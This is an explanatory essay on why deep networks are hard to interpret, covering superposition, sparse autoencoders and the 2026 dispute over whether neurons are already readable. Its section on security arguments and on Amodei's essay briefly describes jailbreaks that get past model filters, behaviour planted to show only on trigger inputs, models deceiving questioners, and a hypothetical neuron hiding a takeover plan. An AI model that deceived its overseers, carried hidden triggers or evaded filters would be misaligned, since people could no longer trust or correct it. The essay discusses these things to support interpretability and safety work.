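# Why the limited interpretability of deep networks may hold back progress and create security risks

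## What does it mean to say that a deep network is not understood?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Programmers write the instructions for the calculations, but they do not choose the millions or billions of numbers used in them. An automatic procedure called training adjusts those numbers until the program does well on a large set of examples. These networks recognise images, play Go and write text and computer code, but their makers often cannot say why a network gave a particular output. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a network produces its outputs. The word also refers to research that seeks this understanding.

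People conclude from the limited interpretability of deep networks that AI cannot keep developing until its makers understand their networks better, and that a network nobody can interpret is a security risk. Whether either conclusion follows depends on what "not understood" means, and the phrase covers several kinds of ignorance.

### Weights, activations and training

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers, and it is deep if it has many layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and one further number, the bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as perhaps the most common function. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each layer takes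 in the activations of the layer before it, and the units between input and output are called hidden units, or neurons. The weights, which people usually take to include the biases, stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

Training begins with small random weights. The procedure runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, computes whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It repeats this many times. The examples specify only the output the network should produce. Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) point out in *Deep Feedforward Networks* that the training data doesn't specify what any middle layer should compute, which is why these layers are called "hidden".

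### A network small enough to understand

The same textbook chapter contains a network that anyone can follow by hand. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and its output should be 1 when exactly one of them is on. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot do this, and the best that a purely linear model can manage is to output 0.5 every time. Two hidden units and an output unit that only adds are enough:

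h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (from −1) | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

A complete description of this network is that h1 counts how many inputs are on, h2 measures how far the count exceeds one, and the output is the count minus twice the excess.

That knowledge also covers inputs outside the four cases in the table. The output depends only on the sum of the inputs. It is zero for any sum below zero, rises to 1 as the sum rises to 1, and then falls without limit. So the inputs 0.5 and 0.5 give 1, although neither input is fully on, and the inputs 3 and 0 give −1. Somebody who had only tested the four cases would have called the network an "exactly one" detector and been wrong about both of these pairs.

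Goodfellow and colleagues picked the weights themselves, and they note that training would usually not find a solution in such clean whole numbers, even for this problem. By contrast, GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons and is small by the standards of 2026. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, a later model, write a short explanation of each neuron, then scored how well the explanation accounted for the neuron's activations. The vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and most of those neurons were not very interesting.

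Even when they score highly, OpenAI's explanations describe what activates a neuron but not what the activation then does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates at full stops, which might make the next word start with a capital letter or help keep count of sentences. Some neurons may also be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them.

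Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, call the usual phrase "black box" not quite right, because researchers understand a network's mathematical operations and can look up every weight, but cannot link the numbers to concepts such as "cat". Lillicrap and Kording (2019), writing from the perspective of neuroscience, made the same observation in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They wrote that one can have a complete description of a network and still not be able to say how it tells a cat from a dog.

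Lillicrap and Kording argued that understanding requires a compact description. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a short set of rules for Go, and a network that plays Go well has to reflect the game's complexity. A network that recognises everyday objects has likewise learned a great many facts about a world full of peculiarities, and they suspected that this knowledge might not compress into anything a person could hold in mind. They acknowledged that this conjecture could be false. It suggests that the difficulty lies more in the size and content of what a network has learned than in neural networks as such. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already remarked that a linear model with very many inputs, or a deep decision tree, may be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

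### Why this output, by what mechanism, and what next time?

"We do not understand this network" can mean that nobody knows why it gave a particular output, by what mechanism it works, or what it will do on inputs nobody has tried. For the three-unit network, one piece of knowledge settles all three questions, but this is not true of every network.

An early driving experiment shows that these kinds of understanding can occur separately. Castelvecchi described it in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016). In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small network to steer a Humvee by copying his own driving. It did well until the vehicle swerved at a bridge and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. Back in the laboratory, he tested the network's responses to many different images and eventually found that it had been using the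 grass at the roadside to tell which way the road ran. The bridge had no grass. He had explained the swerve largely by studying the network's responses, without a full account of how its units turned grass into a steering command. He could now predict trouble on any road without grass beside it, but he still didn't know what other odd cues the network might depend on.

People can also be fairly confident about a system's future behaviour while knowing nothing of its mechanism. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, say that systems that sort mail by postal code or help aircraft avoid collisions need no explanation, either because mistakes do little harm or because engineers have studied the problem and validated the system thoroughly in real use. They argue that explanations are needed when the formal statement of the problem leaves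 something out, so that a good score does not guarantee what people actually want. Lipton similarly argued that people ask for interpretability when performance on the test data diverges from the real consequences of using the system. If future inputs are like those already tested, testing can show how the system will behave. Much of the dispute over both claims is about how often that condition holds.

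### What counts as an explanation

An explanation, here, is any statement, picture or model that someone offers as the reason for an output or for a network's general behaviour. It may be local or global. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) uses "local" for understanding specific decisions and "global" for understanding a model's overall decision logic. "The output is 0 because twice h2 cancelled h1" is a local explanation of what the small network does when both inputs are on. The account of how its output rises and falls with the sum is a global explanation. Local explanations do not automatically add up to a global one, which can be harder to get even for simple models. In linear models, for instance, computing the smallest set of input features that suffices globally is harder than computing the smallest set that suffices for a single decision.

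Explanations also differ in when they are produced. Post hoc explanations are produced after training, for networks that weren't designed to be interpretable. The alternative is to build an interpretable model from the start. Rudner and Toner give the example of a linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling. It has one weight for each input, and these two weights explain how it makes its predictions.

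In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued strongly for using interpretable models when decisions seriously affect people's lives. A post hoc explanation is typically a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin reasoned that a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases. For example, if it agrees with the network 90% of the time, it misleads the other 10%.

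Worse, the imitation can match the model's outputs for different reasons. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Race correlates with both age and criminal history in the data, so a simple imitation that uses race could match the predictions well and lead a judge to believe that the model used race too.

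The small network provides an exact example of this. Suppose somebody explains it with the formula |x1 − x2|, saying it measures how different the inputs are. The formula sounds sensible and agrees with the network in all four cases, but the network adds the inputs and never computes their difference. When both inputs are 0.5, the formula gives 0 and the network gives 1.

The explanation by differences is plausible but not faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when a court relies on it.

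People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation of a network is accurate, since anyone who could would already understand the network. They also cannot infer that an explanation is accurate because it is useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words whenever the network is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Every highlight would be false as an account of what the network did, but users would still make better decisions because the highlighting would look more sensible when the network was right.

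Checking faithfulness therefore takes experiments on the network itself. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports two such experiments on the GPT-2 XL explanations. One tested whether a neuron was active on all and only the texts that its explanation picked out. The other intervened on the neuron to test whether the concept in its explanation affected the model's behaviour through that neuron. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the interventions showed little or no such causal role.

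Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation shorter than the network loses information. They would rather ask whether it is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. They also hold models designed to be readable to the same tests as everything else. Attention weights, which indicate how strongly a language model draws on each word of its input, were once accepted as built-in explanations, until several studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables whose columns already mean something to people, and raw text and images have no such columns.

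### The two claims as arguments

The progress claim has this shape:

1. People understand today's trained networks only in fragments.
2. AI cannot become much more capable unless people understand networks better.
3. So AI will stop becoming much more capable unless interpretability advances.

Many people who say something like this mean something weaker than premise 2, or something different from it. There are at least two other versions in circulation:

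- **Speed:** developers who understand a network can correct and improve it faster. It then follows only that ignorance costs time.
- **Safety:** developers cannot go on to more capable networks at acceptable risk unless they can tell beforehand what those networks will do, and testing alone will not tell them. It then follows that they ought not to continue without better understanding, though they may well be able to.

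Each version of the claim needs different evidence. The claim of strict necessity fails if capabilities improve greatly while understanding stays poor. Comparing projects with and without readable models could support the claim about speed. Rudin describes an effort to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1%, but being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly. This is only one project, however, and its best models were sparse models, not deep networks. The safety claim could be true however much progress occurs, so impressive new systems don't refute it.

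"Understand" is also ambiguous in all three, because it could refer to the finished network or to the recipe (the architecture, the measure of error and the learning rule). Lillicrap and Kording considered the recipe far better understood, and far more useful to somebody building the next network. A defender of the progress claim has to mean the finished network, because otherwise the claim isn't about interpretability.

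The security claim needs a longer chain:

1. A network can contain flaws that show only on particular inputs, and someone with access to its training can plant behaviour that shows only on particular inputs.
2. Nobody can test more than a tiny share of the possible inputs, while an attacker can search among the rest or hide a trigger there.
3. The only other way to rule out such flaws and tampering is to inspect the weights and activations.
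4. Nobody can yet read weights and activations well enough for that.
5. So nobody can rule out flaws and tampering, and a network is a security risk wherever someone stands to gain from exploiting them.

Arithmetic supports the premise about testing. The small network has four possible inputs if each input value is on or off. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 784 possible pictures, a number with 237 digits. The premise that only inspection could do what testing cannot is easier to dispute. Developers can vet their training data, watch a network in use and limit the damage it could do. These measures lower the risk without anyone inspecting the weights, though it is hard to see how they could eliminate it. Ordinary software also rarely comes with a proof that it has no flaws, so the conclusion is interesting only if networks are much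 worse off in this respect.

Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher, has raised an objection that would defeat both claims. He told Scientific American that people trust their brains all the time without knowing how they work. But that trust rests on long experience of how people fail. Lipton observes that one might reasonably hand control to a model that errs where people err, but that if a model errs on cases people find easy, there is a continuing reason to have a human supervise it. Pomerleau's network failed at a bridge in plain view, where a human driver would have had no trouble.

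### Amodei's version

The best-known recent statement of these worries is Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, borrows his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". An ordinary program does something because a person programmed it to, whereas a network's developers set the conditions for its growth, much as a gardener supplies water and a trellis. The exact structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain.

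Amodei traces many of the risks of AI to this opacity. Developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour that they never intended because they cannot predict it. Asking the system is little help if the behaviour is deceit; he compares it to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. His argument about jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into doing what its makers forbade, has almost the same premises as the claim that limited interpretability creates security risks. Developers put filters on models to stop them from helping with weapons, but users can get round these with jailbreaks, and the only way to discover a jailbreak is to stumble on one that works.

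He makes only a limited claim that opacity holds back progress. He says it keeps AI out of some uses, such as high-stakes financial decisions and mortgage assessments for which the law requires reasons. But he calls the advance of the technology itself "inexorable", which contradicts the idea that AI will stall without interpretability. His main argument is about safety. He considers it basically unacceptable for humanity to deploy highly autonomous systems, central to the economy and national security, in total ignorance of how they work.

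Amodei has a stake in the essay's argument, because Anthropic has its own interpretability team and he announced that the company would try to turn the work into a commercial advantage. Anthropic's goal was that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and a later section discusses whether that is achievable. He bet that a more complete tool, like a medical scan that could find a wide range of faults in even very advanced models, would take five to ten years, which means 2030 to 2035. He also thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027. On his dates, the systems that most need checking could arrive several years before the means to check them. He supported export controls on chips partly because a lead over China might allow more time to develop those means.

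## How readable are the insides of current networks?

Both claims assume that people cannot yet read the insides of trained networks well. For several years, much of the field attributed this difficulty to superposition. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped propose that explanation argued that it was mostly wrong and that networks are much easier to read than people thought.

### Three features in two neurons

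Researchers have often failed to understand networks by the obvious method, which is to take one neuron at a time and look for what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presented a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This neuron, from Google's 2014 image-recognition network InceptionV1, became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to unrelated things. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. For *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a rater at Anthropic scored the interpretability of neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

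According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network has more features to store than it has neurons, so unrelated features share neurons. In a layer with two neurons, the activations are two numbers, which can be plotted as a point in a plane, and each feature is an arrow in that plane. Two features don't interfere with each other if their arrows are at right angles, but the plane has no room for a third arrow at right angles to both. With superposition, the layer stores a third feature anyway, which causes some interference.

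Suppose the layer stores features A, B and C as arrows of length 1, each 120 degrees from the others:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are active, the layer's activations are the sum of their arrows. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching coordinate of that feature's arrow and adding the products. If only one feature is active, reading it gives 1, and reading either of the other two gives −0.5.

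| Active features | Activations | Readouts for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, ReLU removes the negative readouts and recovers the feature perfectly. When two are active, the network recovers each at half strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel, and the output is the same as when no feature is active.

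The arrangement works only if the features seldom occur together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 1% of the occasions when any of them is active, compared with 57% if each is active half the time. Most things that a text can be about are rare, which is why the hypothesis seemed natural for language models. Larger layers could also hold far more features than they have neurons. *What are polysemantic neurons* estimates that n neurons can hold roughly exp(C·n) features, where C is a constant that depends on how much overlap one allows, compared with n features if each has its own neuron.

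The first neuron is hard to interpret on its own, because a value of −0.5 could mean either B or C. The second looks easy to interpret, because when only one feature is active at a time, it is positive only for B and negative only for C. A layer in superposition can therefore contain neurons that look easy to interpret, at least if one reads their positive and negative values separately.

Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the general point that the two ideas are distinct. If a two-neuron layer stored only two features, along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons would respond to both features, but the directions would be at right angles, so neither feature would interfere with the other. A neuron that responds to two features is therefore weak evidence that a network is storing more features than it has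 neurons. Some researchers suspect that superposition also makes networks easier to fool, which a later section discusses.

### Finding the features with a second network

If networks do store features this way, anyone who wants to read them has to find the arrows first. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding them. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Given a list of activations x, it computes

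f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

and its training reduces the average, over many examples, of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

Here f is a list of m feature strengths, usually much longer than x, and x̂ is the approximation of x built from them. The W's are weights and the b's are biases. Each column of W_d is one entry in the dictionary, an arrow like A, B or C. The first term of the loss is large when the rebuilt activations are far from the real ones. The second term is large when many features are active, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer active features. Researchers have to fix the length of W_d's columns, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making every feature strength tiny and every arrow long.

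If an autoencoder had A, B and C as its three dictionary entries and used the readouts in the table, it would rebuild the activations exactly when only one feature was active, but at half strength when A and B were both active. Adding a fourth entry that points along A + B removes this error, provided the autoencoder also doubles each readout and subtracts 1 before applying ReLU. When A and B are both active, the fourth feature comes out at 1 and the others at 0, while A, B and C still work as before when they occur alone. The loss is lower, but the dictionary now lists "A and B together" as a separate feature, even though the layer was built to store three features. The number of features that researchers find this way depends partly on how large a dictionary they provide.

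The method produced features people could understand. In 2024 Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model at the time, using a dictionary of over 30 million features. Amodei's essay mentions one feature for literal or figurative hesitation and another for genres of music that express discontent. Strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model bring up the bridge in almost any conversation, so this feature, at least, affected its behaviour. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the researchers had found only a small fraction. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability work, as raising the possibility that much of a network is "effectively unobservable dark matter".

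Confidence in these dictionaries then declined. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a survey of the field from September 2026, reports that different teams making dictionaries for the same model got different results. Features that had seemed precise also looked vaguer on closer inspection. A feature labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no evident connection to religion. *Methodological disaster zone* reports that sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and using them to steer the models. A later section covers how useful sparse autoencoders are in audits.

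### Was the evidence for superposition misread?

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had never needed to untangle networks, though he presented this as a working hypothesis. He was disputing a view he had helped to spread by co-writing *Zoom In* and starting the OpenAI project that explained the neurons of GPT-2 XL. He now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and was valued by investors at $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The company would benefit if people believed that networks were readable.

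Its best-known example is the neuron for cats and cars. Cammarata had seen its images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might have in common and decided that the neuron detects a V shape. A cat's pointed face has that shape, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. People can usually find something in common between two pictures, so the neuron's responses to other images are better evidence. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it also activates for the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. According to the same article, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. The revised claim is easier to defend, but it corrects the original observation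 less than "it was never a cat and car neuron" would have.

The essay's other evidence from images bears more directly on superposition. *Zoom In* had shown a car feature that seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons in the next layer, as though the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata and Olah had found this circuit in 2019. Cammarata now says that no later neurons use that combination of dog neurons, so the network was not storing the car feature there. This was the only such circuit the two had shown, and he knows of no other published example.

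He also retrained InceptionV1, whose last layer was known for having almost no interpretable neurons. He blames this on the architecture, which made the later layers learn badly. He added improvements that are now standard, kept the model's size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer to be easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks start to combine unrelated features when they run out of space, the smallest versions should have had the most arbitrary neurons. According to Cammarata, they had coarser ones instead, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, which in larger versions divided into neurons for particular cars. This is probably the best evidence in the essay, because the two explanations predict different results. But it comes from one family of image networks, and he decided himself what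 counted as interpretable.

### Recursive generalization

Some neurons, especially in language models, do respond to things with no obvious connection. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect something similar to what it already detects, and then something similar to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but does not contain "iy".

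*I Can See Everything*, a long review of the essay and the reactions to it, reports a harder case. Cammarata found a neuron in a frontier language model that mostly activated on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on strings of Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. He thought he had at last found a neuron that responded to an arbitrary mixture of inputs, until he decoded the strings, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both.

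Under superposition, the features that share a neuron are unrelated, and many other groupings would have served the network almost equally well, so knowing one of the neuron's functions doesn't help a researcher guess the others. Under recursive generalization, a researcher who knows one function can look for related ones and watch them develop during training. This makes research easier, but a short label can still mislead. Someone who trusted the label "detects the letters iy" would not expect the neuron to activate on "do it yourself".

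### From 1.7% to 90%

The figure that drew most attention comes from Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. A model like this keeps a running list of numbers for each token, that is, for each word or piece of a word. This list is the residual stream. Attention layers add information from other tokens to it, and the layers between them contain the neurons, each of which reads the list and adds something to it. In recent models a neuron typically computes

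a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

where x is the residual stream as the neuron receives it, g and u are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smoother relative of ReLU. The neuron then adds a·w to the stream, where w is a third, fixed list. Unlike the output of ReLU, a can be strongly negative, and in that case the neuron adds the opposite of w. Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides as separate "poles".

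Cammarata's team ran preliminary audits to count how many jobs each pole has. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In some smaller samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures. He says his team found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

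These percentages depend on whether weak activations are counted. A neuron for the *Titanic* activates weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump activates weakly on MAGA hats and on people around him. The percentages also depend on what counts as one job, for instance whether similar idioms in two languages are one job or two. The tools also make mistakes, and one gave the *Titanic* neuron unrelated jobs because it used only the text before each activation and not the next word, which was often "boat". Cammarata says that he included a score because early reviewers felt lost without one, and that readers should take it as a rough indication.

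People will compare the 90% with the figure from OpenAI's 2023 project, which the essay gives as about 1.7%. That figure represents the 5,203 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose explanations captured more than half of the variance in their activations. The two studies differ in almost every respect. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

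| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers counted | Neurons | Neurons | Poles |
| Standard | Short explanation captures over half the variance | One main meaning | One main job |
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The first two columns are about the same network, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools or an easier standard, not from newer models having cleaner neurons. We can't tell from the table how much each contributed, but the easier standard probably explains much of the rise. A person could correctly say that a neuron's main job is the *Titanic* and still fail to capture half the variance, because much of it might lie in weak activations on other ships. Counting poles also raises the figure, since a neuron with one job on each side contributes two clean poles, like the second neuron in the example with three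 arrows. Chance matters much less, adding an uncertainty of about four percentage points either way for a random sample of 500.

### Testing descriptions against activations

Goodfire published the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. It relies less on anyone's judgement of what belongs together. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. A further shared expert processes every token.

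To test how many activations matter, they first set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token, leaving the strongest 320 out of 4,096. The model's loss, which measures its prediction error, rose by 2.9%. They conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. That would justify reading the strong activations and largely ignoring the weak ones that make neurons look messy. But the loss is an average over ordinary text, so a behaviour that occurs once in a million tokens could disappear, or could depend entirely on weak activations, without noticeably changing it.

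Tigges and colleagues next looked at what each neuron does within the network. For a given activation, they traced the earlier neurons that drove it and the later ones that used it, which together form a subcircuit. They then grouped similar subcircuits into "modes". Two texts that look unrelated can belong to one mode if the network uses the neuron in the same way for both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The rest had a few modes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. For instance, one neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes.

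Finally, AI research agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and the team tested whether another model could use these descriptions:

- Given only the description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate in a passage, when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions, and putting the simulated activations in its place restored 73% of the damage that could be restored.
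- From the descriptions, a model wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The comparison with random text is an easy test, because a vague description such as "places in the western United States" would do well on it. The simulation is much harder to pass with such a description, and the 73% is impressive compared with the earlier experiments on GPT-2 XL, in which explanations had shown little or no causal role. But the 73% applies only to strong activations, and even for those, about a quarter of the recoverable effect is missing.

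### Do larger models become easier to read?

All of the companion paper's sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured the share of neurons each model had to keep on each token if loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. The share fell with size in all four families of dense models, which use all of their neurons on every token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about twenty times as many on each token.

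| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller absolute allowance, which may explain part of the rise. Even so, the number matters more than the share to somebody who has to account for a particular output, and 286,000 neurons for one token is far more than anyone could go through by hand. The falling share gives a different impression because it suggests that large models are more selective.

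inneratom-ai also qualified the original figure of 7.8%. Goodfire had left the shared expert alone. Once the study counted its neurons too, the same model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if one ranked all of the neurons together. Another check concerned the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the same tokens with k-means, a standard method that simply groups similar items, made the neurons look almost as selective. The study did not run this check on Goodfire's model, and its router depends much less on what the token is, so the result may not carry over.

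None of this contradicts the idea that neurons are useful units. The same post credits Transluce, another interpretability organisation, with showing in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons could be both sparse and faithful. The post also doesn't test the 90% figure, which inneratom-ai plans to test next with a labelling study.

### What a neuron adds to the output

On 23 November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which supports Cammarata using a different approach. Most earlier research had labelled neurons by the inputs that activate them. Shone and Dunlap instead looked at what a neuron contributes to the output, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

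One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", because the tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is the Gospel of John. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated concepts. An automated description of when it activates does not include John.

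Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts in different cases. But the finding removes a serious obstacle to reading a particular output, because a researcher would rarely have to untangle two unrelated meanings from the same neuron. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were more scattered, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally stood for related concepts. Their second paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, uses neurons in audits, which a later section covers.

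### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thought its definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose and several of its examples still looked polysemantic.

Cammarata had already conceded part of this in the essay, where he says that the exact percentage varies with the thresholds and that he doesn't think much in interpretability depends on it. He cares about why things share a neuron. Tigges and colleagues likewise write that whether a neuron counts as having one meaning can depend on what counts as a single concept, and they shifted their attention to what neurons do within circuits. This is a reasonable answer, but it means giving up the 90% figure as a measure of how much anyone understands. The tests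 of descriptions are a better measure, and their results are good but far from complete.

Nanda's other objection, reported by Hindustan Times, is that people might understand some of what a neuron does and still find it hard to guarantee a complete picture. In the newspaper's absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it activates together with a representation of socks. The papers from Goodfire and Anthropic don't answer this objection, because describing what a neuron usually does doesn't show that it never does anything else.

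Anthropic had already run into a version of this problem with SoLU, an activation function designed to make neurons easier to read. *Anthropic's SoLU Softmax Linear Unit* describes a suspicion that the function had created two tiers of features. Those in the first tier lined up with neurons and dominated the activations. Those in the second lined up with no neuron and had a large effect only when first-tier features were absent. If current models have a similar second tier, a method that keeps only the strongest activations would tend to miss it.

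### What a readable neuron leaves open

In the small network from the previous section, h1 counts the inputs that are on, h2 measures the excess over one, and the output h1 − 2·h2 is 1 when exactly one input is on. If we change one weight so that the output is h1 − h2, both neurons and their descriptions stay the same, but the output is now 1 when at least one input is on. So even a perfect description of every neuron isn't enough to determine what a network computes. We also need to know how the neurons combine, which in a large model means following hundreds of thousands of them for each token.

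Before the dispute began, researchers had raised this problem in a 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, where they asked how understanding a model's pieces could lead to understanding the whole model. Cammarata is optimistic. He thinks understanding accumulates as in a jigsaw puzzle, because each explanation limits what the neighbouring parts can be doing, so it may be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out the one part that somebody cares about, such as deception. He calls the strongest form of this idea, that it might be most of what interpretability needs, "highly speculative". Nobody has yet understood a whole large language model this way, so there is no example to judge the idea by.

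Neurons are also only part of a transformer, which has attention layers that control what information moves between tokens. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. If that is right, the neurons may be easier to interpret than the stream they read from and write to.

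Some concepts seem to have a shape that can't be seen in any single neuron. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* describes days of the week and months of the year as loops in the space of activations, and the years of history as a smooth curve. Someone who examined one neuron at a time might find a neuron for Tuesdays but miss the loop, which the model may use to calculate what day comes three days later.

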